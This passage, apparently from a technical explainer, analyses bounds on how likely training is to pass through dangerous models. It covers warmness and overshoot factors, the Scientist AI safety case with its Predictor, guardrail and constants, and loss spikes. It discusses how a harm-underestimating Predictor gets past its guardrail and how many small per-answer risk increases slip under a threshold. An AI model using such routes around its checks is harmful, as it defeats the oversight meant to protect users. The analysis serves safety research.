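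The difficulty is that M can be very large. Suppose the start is a Gaussian centred on the minimum, with 0.9 of the equilibrium spread in every direction. The ratio of starting density to equilibrium density is then largest at the centre, where it equals 0.9^(−d) for d parameters. This makes M about 38,000 with 100 parameters and about 6 × 10⁴⁵ with 1,000. Moving the centre of the 100-parameter start 5 units away from the minimum raises M to about 10³³. M is infinite if the starting spread is larger than the equilibrium spread in even one direction, or if the run starts from a single point.

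For the centred start, the general bound is usually tighter than the ceiling. The start's chi-squared distance is only 5.3 in 100 dimensions, because most of the starting probability lies where the density ratio is moderate. For a failure set with p = 10⁻⁶, the ceiling is 3.8%, while the general bound begins at 0.23% and then falls. The ceiling is initially lower only for failure sets with p below about 4 in a billion.

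In sampling theory, the study of how fast random algorithms reach a target distribution, M is called warmness. *Minimax Mixing Time of the Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm for Log-Concave Sampling* (2021) cites a bound of κ^(d/2) on the warmness of a standard Gaussian start. It calls such a start "exponentially-warm" and acknowledges that much better ones are not always available in practice.

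The ceiling also depends on continuous time, because the averaging argument fails for a discrete run that doesn't settle into exactly μ. The ceiling still holds for the Metropolis-adjusted algorithm, which rejects some proposed steps to keep μ as the exact equilibrium, but developers don't train large models this way.

### The overshoot factor

To see how far the probability of a slice can rise, Oberman follows a run that starts from a Gaussian centred on the minimum with variance σ₀² in every direction. The run stays Gaussian and centred, and its variance v moves steadily from σ₀² to the equilibrium variance. Its density at distance B from the minimum is

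(2πv)^(−d/2) e^(−B²/2v)

The logarithm of this density has the derivative (B²/v − d)/2v with respect to v, so the density is highest when v = B²/d. Dividing that peak by the density at the start, and writing u = B²/(dσ₀²), gives the overshoot factor:

exp(d(u − 1 − log u)/2)

The ratio u compares the squared distance of the slice with the typical squared distance of the start. If they match, u is 1 and the factor is 1. For u = 2 and d = 100, it is about 4.6 million. (Oberman's symbol for this factor, C_bad, also appears in the Scientist AI argument, for a different constant.)

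The factor measures growth from the starting mass, which may be far below the equilibrium mass. A run reaches the full factor only if its variance passes through B²/d. Suppose the variance is ½ at the start and 1 at equilibrium, with 100 parameters. A thin slice at distance 10 then has u = 2. But the variance approaches 1 from below and reaches it only in the limit, so the occupancy probability rises 4.6-million-fold towards its equilibrium value through ordinary settling, without ever exceeding it. Oberman gives a slice of the equilibrium shell as his example of exponential swelling, but a centred start of this kind produces no swelling there.

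A slice between the starting shell and the equilibrium shell does swell above its equilibrium mass. For example, if the curvature is ½ instead of 1, the equilibrium variance is 2 and the equilibrium shell moves out to a distance of about 14. The run's variance then passes 1 at t = 0.41, when the slice at distance 10 holds 4.6 million times its starting mass and about 16,000 times its equilibrium mass.

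When curvatures differ between directions, each direction has its own ratio uᵢ, and the overshoot is at most the product of the separate factors. The overshoot reaches this bound only if all directions peak at the same time, which they generally don't.

### The angular bound

The probability of being in the failure set can stay very small even when the overshoot factor is large. A centred run on a loss with equal curvatures is equally likely to lie in every direction from the minimum. Its probability of being in a slice therefore never exceeds R, the fraction of all directions that the slice covers, however large the overshoot factor is. In 100 dimensions, even a slice that extends 60 degrees from its axis covers only about 5 in 100 million directions.

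Unequal curvatures weaken this protection, because the run spreads farther along flat directions than along steep ones and its position leans towards them. If the starting variance lies between the smallest and largest equilibrium variances, Oberman's bound becomes

P(Qₜ ∈ A) ≤ R·κ^(d/2)

For the same 60-degree slice and 100 parameters, the loss factor soon overwhelms R:

| Condition number κ | Loss factor κ^(d/2) | Bound on occupancy | Largest angle at which the bound shrinks with d |
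|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000005% | 90° |
| 1.1 | 117 | 0.0006% | 72° |
| 1.3 | 500,000 | 2.5% | 61° |
| 2 | 10¹⁵ | none | 45° |

The last column follows because R shrinks roughly like (sin α)^d, so the product shrinks only if sin α is below 1/√κ. At κ = 1000, a modest value for a neural network, the slice would have to extend less than 2 degrees from its axis. For the loss factor to stay small at every angle, κ − 1 must be on the order of 1/d. With a billion parameters, the curvatures would have to agree to within a few parts in a billion.

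The full factor is a worst case, which arises for a narrow slice around the flattest direction when nearly all the other directions have the highest curvature. A slice around a steep direction can be rarer than you would expect from R, so the risk depends on how the failure set lies relative to the flat directions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes a related point about its Scientist AI argument, which doesn't require equal curvatures but does require that harmful changes show up in the loss and don't line up with the flattest, highest-volume directions.

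The angular bound can fail when a run starts away from the minimum, even with equal curvatures. Suppose a run with 100 parameters starts at distance 40 from the minimum, on the axis of the 60-degree slice, and the slice extends from distance 10 to distance 30. At t = log 2 the run is typically about 22 from the minimum and 23 degrees off the axis, so it is almost certainly inside the slice. The occupancy probability at that time is about 40 million times the equilibrium mass. This case is more relevant than the centred one because training usually starts far from its endpoint.

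### The shape of real failure sets

Oberman proves the results for the three shapes only on quadratic losses with equal curvatures, where he knows every mode exactly. For a neural network, nobody appears to have published a measurement of a failure set's local rate, conductance or overlap with the slow modes. The closest experiments are on the region around a safe model.

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), researchers changed the weights of the chat model LLaMA2-7B along random directions and measured how often attacks on it succeeded. Nearby models were about as safe as the original, which suggested a "safety basin" around it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) runs a similar test with 100 random directions per model and describes the edge of the basin as a sudden collapse in safety. If this picture is right, the nearby failure set is everything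 outside a bounded region, a shape that isn't among Oberman's three. The failure set's mass at equilibrium could be close to 1 if the basin is smaller than the shell on which a noisy run settles.

Testing random directions is a poor way to find a slice, however. In only 100 dimensions, searching both ways along 100 random directions has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the 60-degree slice, and language models have billions of dimensions. *AsFT* (2025) questions the assumption that all directions are alike. It finds that a model stays safe over a substantial range along the direction in which safety training moved it, and describes the safe region as a narrow basin. Fine-tuning follows gradients, which can point straight at an edge that random probes would miss.

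Scherlis and Belrose (2025) ran into the same problem when measuring volume in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They wanted the probability that randomly drawn parameters fall in a region around a trained model where behaviour stays nearly the same. Their basic method measures how far the region extends along random directions and averages the resulting volumes. With high probability, this estimate is millions of orders of magnitude too small, because the few directions in which the region extends farthest contribute nearly all the volume. They correct for much of this by sampling flat directions more often. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000.

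Applying this method to an unsafe model would roughly estimate the size of one piece of a failure set, not the whole set. It would also measure that piece under the distribution of initial parameters, whereas p refers to the equilibrium of noisy training. Scherlis and Belrose warn that Langevin dynamics would take unrealistically long to reach equilibrium in a deep network. So even if we measured p, we would still not know how likely an actual training run is to enter the failure set.

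## A safety case that bounds every step of training

The bounds so far compare a training run with the equilibrium of noisy training, which a deep network may never reach. The Scientist AI argument compares the run with random initialisation instead. Yoshua Bengio and fifteen co-authors published it as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* in June 2026 and revised it in July. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, presents the work as a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The main theorem addresses the worry that training might pass through dangerous models on its way to a safe one. Oberman, one of the co-authors, wrote his own paper to supply the training dynamics that the joint paper leaves abstract.

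### The Predictor and its guardrail

The Predictor is a model that takes a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, computed by taking a broad range of possible explanations of the world and reweighting each one by how well it explains a fixed dataset. Every record is marked either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as a claim somebody made. The Predictor is supposed to work out what is true from who said what, whereas a model trained on ordinary text learns to imitate what people say. Training minimises a loss J that is zero only when every answer matches the posterior.

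All of this is still a design. Bengio and his co-authors state what the data preparation must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and they don't report having trained a Predictor.

The guardrail is software that releases or withholds answers. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a harmful event H, compared with withholding it. (An event with probability p has log-odds log(p/(1 − p)).) If the increase reaches a threshold α, the guardrail withholds the answer. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by 2.3, and a guardrail with α = 1 would withhold the answer.

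A Predictor that underestimates harm can get past this check, because the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates. The definition of a dangerous Predictor therefore uses the posterior's estimates instead. A Predictor is dangerous if, according to the posterior, deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit A_safe over the whole deployment. That increase is the alarm function, A_safe is its threshold, and the dangerous Predictors form the failure set. Since the posterior reflects only what the dataset supports, a real hazard that left no trace in the data doesn't count as danger under this definition.

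### Training that never rewards consequences

The main condition is that training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that the loss, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint must not favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have when deployed. Training may still teach the Predictor to forecast consequences accurately. Developers may add the observed effects of a deployed Predictor to the data for a future run, but may not use them to steer the current one.

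This condition excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, so the argument doesn't cover runs like OpenAI's on 20 September, in which a model acted through tools during training.

Bengio and his co-authors also state the condition as a symmetry, and illustrate it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor publishes a probability that the next move is upward, and this becomes the true probability as long as it lies between ¼ and ¾. Swapping up and down throughout the future changes neither the past nor the prior. A Predictor that respects this symmetry and leans upward at −3 must therefore lean downward equally at 3. It can't steer the number to 5 from both −3 and 3, because that would take an upward lean at both. It can still hold the number at 0, since swapping up and down leaves that goal unchanged.

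The posterior has this symmetry, but a randomly initialised Predictor will almost certainly lack it. The requirement is therefore that training treats a Predictor and its mirror image alike. If initialisation is symmetric too, then at every step a Predictor that steers to 5 is as likely as one that steers to −5. Each has probability at most one half, so this symmetry alone does not make dangerous Predictors rare.

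### The theorem

Training lowers the loss, so a trained Predictor has a loss that hardly any random one has. To compare like with like, the argument divides the range of losses into narrow bands of equal width. For a band B, let r₀(B) be the share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a loss in B, and let rₜ(B) be the same share among Predictors at step t of training. Two constants summarise these shares:

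R_shell = the largest r₀(B) in any band

C_bad = the smallest number for which rₜ(B) ≤ C_bad · r₀(B) in every band and at every step

So R_shell measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training, and C_bad measures how much training can enrich them among Predictors of similar loss. The proof takes three lines:

P(dangerous at step t) = Σ rₜ(B) · P(loss in B at step t)

≤ Σ C_bad · r₀(B) · P(loss in B at step t)

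≤ C_bad · R_shell

The sums run over all bands. The last line holds because r₀(B) never exceeds R_shell and the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two bands. At initialisation, 1 in a million Predictors in the high-loss band and 2 in a million in the low-loss band are dangerous, so R_shell is 2 in a million. Later, 90% of runs are in the low-loss band. The dangerous share has grown fivefold in that band and stayed the same in the high-loss band. If C_bad is 5, the theorem gives a bound of 10 in a million, and the true probability is 9.1 in a million. The move from high to low loss does not itself count towards C_bad, because each comparison is within one band.

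The proof does not refer to gradients, neural networks or honesty. Bengio and his co-authors call the theorem algebraic once one grants their requirement on enrichment, which is that C_bad be finite. This requirement is very weak, because with a finite number of bands, every training process meets it unless it can produce Predictors that were impossible at initialisation. Even a process that always ends at a dangerous Predictor meets it. If one in a billion Predictors in a band is dangerous at first and all of them are dangerous later, C_bad is a billion and the bound is 1, so the theorem is still true but offers no protection.

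The bound has the same form as Oberman's ceiling, M·p. The starting distribution determines M, but C_bad depends on the whole course of training, and no comparable result limits it.

### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and his co-authors imagine the Predictor as the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. The Predictor would have to misjudge the risk 10,000 times, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that made all of them would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that this is only an illustration. Independence is doubtful, because a single faulty belief about how such harm develops could produce all 10,000 mistakes.

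*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) had claimed that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small volume of the space of predictors. An appendix to the 2026 paper supports a version of this claim by counting dimensions. A Predictor's errors can be represented as a vector with d_B coordinates, one for each possible question. The loss band roughly fixes the vector's length, and the harm depends on only m_H of its coordinates. If every direction is equally likely, those m_H coordinates hold m_H/d_B of the squared length on average. In a dangerous Predictor, they must hold a much larger share, v.

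With d_B = 200, m_H = 2 and v = ½, the exact probability is 2^(−99), or about e^(−69). The general bound in the appendix gives e^(−161), which can't be right because it is below the exact probability. The two arguments of its divergence formula appear to be in the wrong order. Swapping them gives e^(−64), and the probability still falls exponentially with d_B if v stays fixed.

Whether v stays fixed is a harder question. Suppose for simplicity that the loss is the mean squared error over all questions. Adding questions at the same loss then makes the arrow longer, while the errors needed for harm stay the same size, so they account for a shrinking share of the total. Let s be the mean squared error that the harm requires on its own m_H questions, divided by the mean squared error over all questions. For s above 1 and large d_B, the corrected bound becomes

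exp(−m_H (s − 1 − log s)/2)

and the number of possible questions has dropped out. With m_H = 100, the bound is e^(−45) if harm takes three times the average squared error, but 41% if it takes only 1.2 times the average. Under this assumption, dangerous Predictors are rare because the harm needs many errors that are large for the current loss. The protection is therefore weakest early in training, when large errors are normal.

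### How much training can raise their share

The argument for a modest C_bad is that training has nothing to aim with. The optimiser sees gradients, prediction errors and curvature, but no label says which Predictors are dangerous. If their share within a band grows, this must come from an accidental correlation between danger and something the optimiser does see. The appendix turns this into a bound for each band:

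rₜ(B) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − S)

Here S is the exponent from the dimension count and N is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. K₀ allows for an initialisation that isn't neutral. K is the logarithm of the largest factor by which knowing the optimiser's information could raise the probability that a Predictor is dangerous.

Bengio and his co-authors expect K and log N to grow only with m_H, and they rely on S to outweigh both because it grows with the far larger d_B. If S also grows only with m_H, as it does under mean squared error, the terms are of similar size and the bound may not be small.

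K also depends on how much information one counts. If the full gradient identifies the Predictor exactly, it also determines whether that Predictor is dangerous, so K completely cancels the rarity of dangerous Predictors and the bound is 1. The paper calls K a worst case because the true enrichment is an average over the dangerous Predictors, but it does not estimate that average.

Curvature alone can produce a large enrichment. In one example, the loss is the bowl J = ½(x² + 25y²), x and y both start from a standard normal distribution, and the failure set is a thin wedge around the valley floor where 5|y| is at most a thousandth of |x|. Among random starts with a loss near 0.18, about 6 in 10,000 lie in the wedge. By t = 0.5, gradient flow has shrunk y by a factor of about 270,000 and x by a factor of only 1.6. Nearly every run with a loss near 0.18 is then in the wedge, so C_bad is at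 least 1,700.

Training in this example responds only to the loss, yet it enriches the failure set because the set lies where descent leads. If the wedge is thin in every steep direction, the enrichment grows exponentially with the number of steep directions. C_bad can therefore be large even when no signal favours harm, so a developer also needs some reason to think that dangerous Predictors don't collect on the valley floor.

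Oberman's overshoot factor is also written C_bad, but it measures something different. It compares the probability of the failure set at two times, across all losses, whereas the theorem's C_bad compares shares within one loss band. In the 100-dimensional example, the overshoot is 4.6 million, or e^(15.3), while the theorem's C_bad is 1, because the run stays equally likely to lie in every direction and the slice's share of each thin band therefore never changes. The overshoot shows that ordinary training can multiply a tiny probability by an exponential factor, but it can't be used as a value for the within-band constant.

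Suppose C_bad is a factor of that size, e^(15.3), and R_shell is e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. Their product is e^(−4.7), so the theorem bounds the chance of a dangerous Predictor at 0.9% for each step. Summing these bounds limits the chance of ever entering the failure set, but the sum reaches 1 after about 110 steps and then rules nothing out. With the same R_shell, a bound of one in a million per step would require C_bad to be below 500, and it already exceeds that in the two-parameter bowl.

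### Trying to refute the constants

Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either constant in practice. They propose tests that could refute a claim that R_shell is small, though they accept that the tests could not certify it. Researchers would sample many random initialisations and many independent training runs, sort the Predictors by loss, and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones, especially the bands where training ends up. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would count against the claim. They also suggest using methods from statistical physics to sample Predictors at a chosen loss, and Langevin dynamics as a further probe.

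Even refutation is difficult. R_shell measures how common dangerous Predictors are in a band, and an adversarial search can only show that they exist. Random sampling can estimate how common they are, but to support a share below 2 in a billion with 95% confidence, researchers would have to draw about 1.5 billion Predictors from the band and find none that are dangerous.

They would also have to reach the right band, and random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance of drawing a random network in the region around one small trained language model at about one in 10^360,000,000. A low-loss band contains many such regions, but drawing random networks until one lands in the band is still almost certainly hopeless.

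Trained Predictors are much easier to collect, and they test the product of the two constants. If 3 out of 100 independent runs with similar losses were dangerous, a product of one in a thousand would be very hard to defend. This would not show whether R_shell or C_bad had been underestimated, but a developer who only wants to know whether the bound is credible doesn't need to separate them.

Researchers could check C_bad separately. They could take Predictors with matching losses, choose a harmless behaviour as a stand-in for danger, and train a classifier to predict that behaviour from gradients, errors and curvature. If the classifier did well, K would be large. If it failed, that would be encouraging, though the result might not carry over to real danger.

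Published criticism of Scientist AI does not yet appear to address these constants. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI, and that Bengio's method would fall short for both practical and theoretical reasons. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late. These objections concern the whole programme and would still matter if both constants turned out to be small.

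### Failure sets that cost almost no loss

Oberman assumes an energy gap and says the guardrail has to handle failure sets that the loss can't distinguish from safe ones. The Scientist AI theorem doesn't assume a gap. Only the posterior has zero loss, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, every dangerous Predictor has some loss. That loss may be tiny, and a safe Predictor may have exactly the same loss. The theorem allows for this because it takes into account how common dangerous Predictors are at each loss.

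Counting doesn't help if the dangerous errors are common and add little to the loss. For example, if the loss is J = ½(x² + 0.01y²) and every setting with |y| > 1 is dangerous, then dangerous settings exist at every loss above 0.005. In a thin band at a loss of 0.02, y ranges from −2 to 2, while x ranges only from −0.2 to 0.2. If initialisation spreads settings evenly over the plane, two thirds of that band is dangerous, so R_shell is at least two thirds.

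Bengio and his co-authors increase the loss from such errors by requiring training to give safety-relevant questions at least a fixed share of the total weight. If the questions behind a particular harm have a total weight of w, and causing the harm requires a mean squared error of at least c on them, a dangerous Predictor has a loss of at least wc. Below that loss the failure set is empty, which restores an energy gap. But there may be so many safety-relevant questions that the few behind any one harm still have very little weight.

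The guardrail can't make up for this by itself. It works when the Predictor estimates harm accurately, for instance when it flags a user's dangerous request. But if the Predictor underestimates harm, the guardrail can let its harmful answers through. Dangerous Predictors are by definition the ones whose harm gets past the guardrail, so training has to keep them rare. Oberman's division of labour therefore fails for errors in the harm estimates, unless the guardrail uses a separate Predictor that doesn't share those errors.

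Bengio and his co-authors offer a fallback for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit of infinite training. This argument doesn't depend on either constant, but it gives no guarantee for a checkpoint saved during training or for a run that stops early.

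The fallback also requires the posterior to be safe over the whole deployment, which the guardrail's check on each answer doesn't guarantee. Suppose α is 0.05 and the system releases 1,000 answers, each raising the log-odds of harm by 0.01. The guardrail passes them all. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, and the probability of a harm rises from one in a million to about 2%. The paper suggests dividing the total allowance A_safe among the releases in a deployment of limited length. With A_safe = 1 and 1,000 releases, each answer could then add at most 0.001, so the guardrail would have to detect increases in risk of about 0.1%.

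## Loss spikes in neural network training

Developers can't easily tell whether a run has passed through a deceptive model, but they can see the loss at every step. If the failure set is every parameter setting with a loss above some threshold, the training log shows each time the run enters it. Neural network training enters such sets many times. In a loss spike, the loss jumps within a few steps and then usually falls back to about where it was.

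Exact gradient descent with a step size h below 2/L could never produce a loss spike, because the loss would never rise. The failure set here contains only high-loss settings, so it has an energy gap by definition. Spikes still happen because the sharpness of a neural network often doesn't stay below 2/h.

### When the curvature exceeds 2/h

The loss is roughly quadratic near any parameter setting, so the factor 1 − hλ from the convex case still applies along a direction of curvature λ. Once λ exceeds 2/h, this factor is below −1, and each jump across the valley is larger than the last. With h = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At λ = 210, the displacement grows by 10% per step and the resulting loss by 21%.

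Momentum changes the threshold. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) proves that the threshold is (2 + 2β)/h for the heavy-ball method, or 3.8/h at β = 0.9. For Nesterov's method with the same β, it is only about 1.36/h.

If the loss were exactly quadratic, the growth would never stop. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the parameters change, and a model with two parameters is enough to show how this can end a spike.

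### A spike in six steps

Take the loss

J(u, v) = (uv)²/2

This is the squared error of a tiny network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, when the input is 1 and the correct output is 0. Every point on either axis is a minimum. With step size 1 the threshold is 2, and one step of gradient descent is

u′ = u − pv, v′ = v − pu, where p = uv

Multiplying the two new coordinates gives the new p, and adding their squares gives the new value of s = u² + v²:

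p′ = p(1 − s + p²)

s′ = s + p²(s − 4)

The loss is p²/2. The sharpness equals s on the axes and is somewhat larger elsewhere, where it is (s + √(s² + 12p²))/2. The table shows a run starting from u = 1.6, v = 0.1.

| Step | p | s | Sharpness | Loss | Loss above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 2.57 | 2.60 | 0.013 | no |
| 1 | −0.247 | 2.53 | 2.60 | 0.031 | no |
| 2 | 0.364 | 2.44 | 2.60 | 0.066 | yes |
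| 3 | −0.477 | 2.24 | 2.51 | 0.114 | yes |
| 4 | 0.482 | 1.84 | 2.16 | 0.116 | yes |
| 5 | −0.291 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.042 | no |
| 6 | 0.073 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.003 | no |

At first p² is small, so each step multiplies p by about −1.5, and by step 4 the loss is nine times its starting value. But as long as s is below 4, it falls at every step, and it falls faster the larger p becomes. Once s − p² is below 2, p shrinks and the loss drops sharply. The run spends three steps in the region where the loss is above 0.05.

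In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) derive these two equations for a network of any width and call the process a catapult. If s starts above 4, it grows instead of shrinking and the run diverges. So in this model the largest usable step is twice the step at which spikes begin. In their experiments on networks with the common ReLU activation, the ratio was about six.

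A low starting loss does not prevent a spike. When training starts from v = 0.001, a hundred times closer to the valley floor, the initial loss is about 0.000001. The loss still peaks at 0.11, at step 14, and is again above 0.05 for three steps.

The spike also changes where the run ends. Gradient flow from (1.6, 0.1) keeps u² − v² constant and ends at u = 1.60, while the run in the table ends at u = 1.05. Both endpoints have zero loss. If every setting with u between 1.0 and 1.2 were unsafe, the spike would take the model from safe to unsafe, and the recovered loss would not show the change.

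The run can recover because this loss has minima of every sharpness down to zero. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar study the same network with a correct output of 1, which makes the loss ½(1 − uv)². The flattest minimum of that loss has a sharpness of 2, so no minimum is stable for any step size above 1. They prove that gradient descent with such a step size fails to converge from almost every starting point.

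### Why runs drift up to the threshold

The run in the table starts above the threshold, but most networks start well below it and reach it during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues showed this with full-batch gradient descent, which uses exact gradients. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they call progressive sharpening.

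With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 and the run began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. At first the oscillations were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling. The loss first spiked about 215 iterations after the sharpness crossed the threshold. The run did not diverge but entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 and the loss moved up and down while falling over the long run.

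They found the same pattern in many architectures, including a Transformer trained on text. When they cut the step size partway through one run, which raised the threshold, the sharpness immediately began to rise towards the new value. A smaller step therefore only delays the sharpness from reaching the threshold, unless the step is small enough that the sharpness never reaches it during the run.

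Using a step size small enough to avoid the edge of stability can make training much slower. When gradient flow was followed numerically for VGG, an image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the stability threshold throughout, the step size would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 iterations. That is about fifty times the 329 iterations it took with a step size of 0.16.

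These numbers assume exact gradients. With minibatches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, but larger steps and smaller batches still push training towards flatter regions.

### How far the run swings out

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the run keeps coming back. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/h. Keeping one more term of the loss than the quadratic approximation does, they obtain

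xₖ₊₁ = −(1 + hyₖ)xₖ

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + h(r − cxₖ²/2)

Here r is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and c is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. While x is small, y rises steadily. Once y is positive, x grows, and when x exceeds δ = √(2r/c), y starts to fall. After y drops below zero, x shrinks and the cycle repeats. The two-parameter example has no progressive sharpening, so it produces only one spike.

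The continuous-time version of these equations has a conserved quantity that can be used to calculate the peak value of x. If x is δ/100 when the sharpness crosses the threshold, it peaks at about 3.4δ; if x is δ/10,000, it peaks at about 4.6δ. A smaller x at the crossing therefore leads to a higher peak, but here making x 100 times smaller raises the peak by only about a third.

Damian and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, the run stays throughout within a distance δ, up to logarithmic factors, of a path that descends the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/h. The run therefore cannot reach failure sets that lie beyond that distance from the path. The proof assumes that only one curvature has reached 2/h, but in practice several often do.

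In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) handle any number of directions by following the average path instead of the individual swings. The resulting equation, the central flow, describes descent on the loss plus a curvature penalty just strong enough to stop the sharpness rising past 2/h. When they trained an image classifier, the training run stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow after the sharpness reached 2/h. The derivation is informal and covers only exact gradients.

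A developer who uses gradient flow to predict whether a run will enter a failure set will therefore follow the wrong path once the run reaches the threshold. The central flow, which tracks the run's average path, is a better guide, but the run oscillates around it and can enter a failure set that the average path avoids.

Networks tend to finish training with a sharpness just below their threshold, but the two-parameter example finishes at 1.09, far below its threshold of 2. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, construct a simple function for which training ends with a sharpness close to the threshold, and prove why this happens in a large region around the function's minima.

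### Examples that pull in opposite directions

The equations describe how the run oscillates but not what changes in the model. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) investigated those changes by recording the loss on each training image. At each step, they picked the images whose loss had risen or fallen most and grouped them by eye.

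The groups came in opposing pairs. In CIFAR-10, for instance, a bright blue sky usually means an aeroplane, but some pictures of birds and other things have one too. A step that strengthens the link between sky and aeroplane lowers the loss on aeroplanes and raises it on the other images with blue sky. The next step does the reverse. These swings grow until the overall loss spikes.

The early swings barely change the average loss because the groups are small. If a group makes up 0.1% of the data and its loss rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.005. Yet with the usual cross-entropy loss, a rise of 5 means the model assigns the correct answer a probability about 150 times lower. An alarm based on the average loss therefore might not go off even when the model fails badly on a few kinds of input.

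Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that opposing groups also cause progressive sharpening. As a network amplifies the features it needs, a small change in how it uses a strong feature like sky affects the loss more. They prove this for a two-layer linear network with a rare feature that points both ways equally often. The sharpness first falls as the network learns to balance the two groups, then climbs. They do not prove the oscillation that follows, and they only conjecture that opposing groups directly cause the edge of stability.

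The pattern persists with minibatch noise, though the groups no longer alternate at every step. Rosenfeld and Risteski also compared optimisers on a small network. Plain stochastic gradient descent bounced across the valley, while Adam, the usual choice for language models, moved more smoothly along one side.

### Spikes in language models

Adam has an instability of its own because it divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. When gradients shrink, this average decays and the steps get longer. According to *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), the curvature, rescaled in the same way as the steps, can then exceed the stability threshold and set off a spike. The average reacts slowly when the gradients grow again, so the instability persists.

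The speed of the reaction depends on a setting called β₂. Suppose the average is 1 and a gradient of size 10 arrives. With β₂ = 0.999, the average rises to 1.1 and the step length falls by about 5%. With β₂ = 0.95, the average rises to nearly 6 and the step length falls by 59%. In a test on a 187-million-parameter language model, lower values of β₂ produced fewer spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* notes that many large models already use 0.95 or less, and that the shape of the loss probably also contributes to spikes in large runs.

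Loss spikes still occur in large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. In the six runs that held the learning rate at its peak for most of training, between 43% and 67% of the spikes came in the first 40% of the run. Evenly spread spikes would give 40%, so in some of these runs spikes hardly became rarer. In a smaller run with a steadily falling learning rate, 91% came in the first 40%. A falling learning rate keeps raising the threshold, which would explain the difference.

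Developers often respond to a bad spike by resuming training from an earlier checkpoint. In the first phase of the largest run, 69% of the spikes occurred on branches that the developers later discarded. An audit of only the checkpoints that led to the final model would miss these spikes, even though training passed through them. The size of the gradient was a warning sign only in the last ten steps before a spike, which leaves little time to intervene.

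Other teams intervene on single updates. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, describes a system that detects spikes, skips the affected updates, and returns their data to later batches. If a spike persists, it lowers the learning rate.

Spikes may be entirely avoidable. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports none during the entire pre-training of a large language model, and attributes this to extra normalisation layers and a smaller initialisation. However, this is only one run, and the explanation comes from the model's developers.

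*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of remedies in models of 162 million and 404 million parameters, trained at a high learning rate with five random seeds per remedy. The results suggest that a remedy's effects may not carry over from one model to another, and that preventing spikes and improving final loss are separate goals. Replacing Adam with momentum descent in the output layer cut the spike score from 0.088 to 0.038 in the smaller model, but only from 0.085 to 0.069 in the larger one. Row-centering gave the smaller model its best final loss and the larger model its worst. Another remedy, z-loss, greatly improved the larger model's final loss without clearly reducing spikes.

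### A steady direction after a chaotic start

Training is less erratic than all this suggests. In *No Wrong Turns*, Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023) trained each network twice in the same way. They recorded the final weights from the first run, then measured the angle between each minibatch step in the second run and the straight line to those weights.

No step pointed away from the endpoint for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 or for a small language model, but a few did on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The steps pointed only slightly toward the endpoint. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between a step and the direction to the endpoint was mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02, so the angle was about 89 degrees. Some agreement between the two directions is inevitable, because the endpoint is wherever the steps led.

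A run can pass this test and still spike, entering a high-loss failure set on the way to its endpoint. In the two-parameter example, every step points towards the final setting in this sense, and the distance to that setting shrinks at each step, including the four steps over which the loss rises ninefold.

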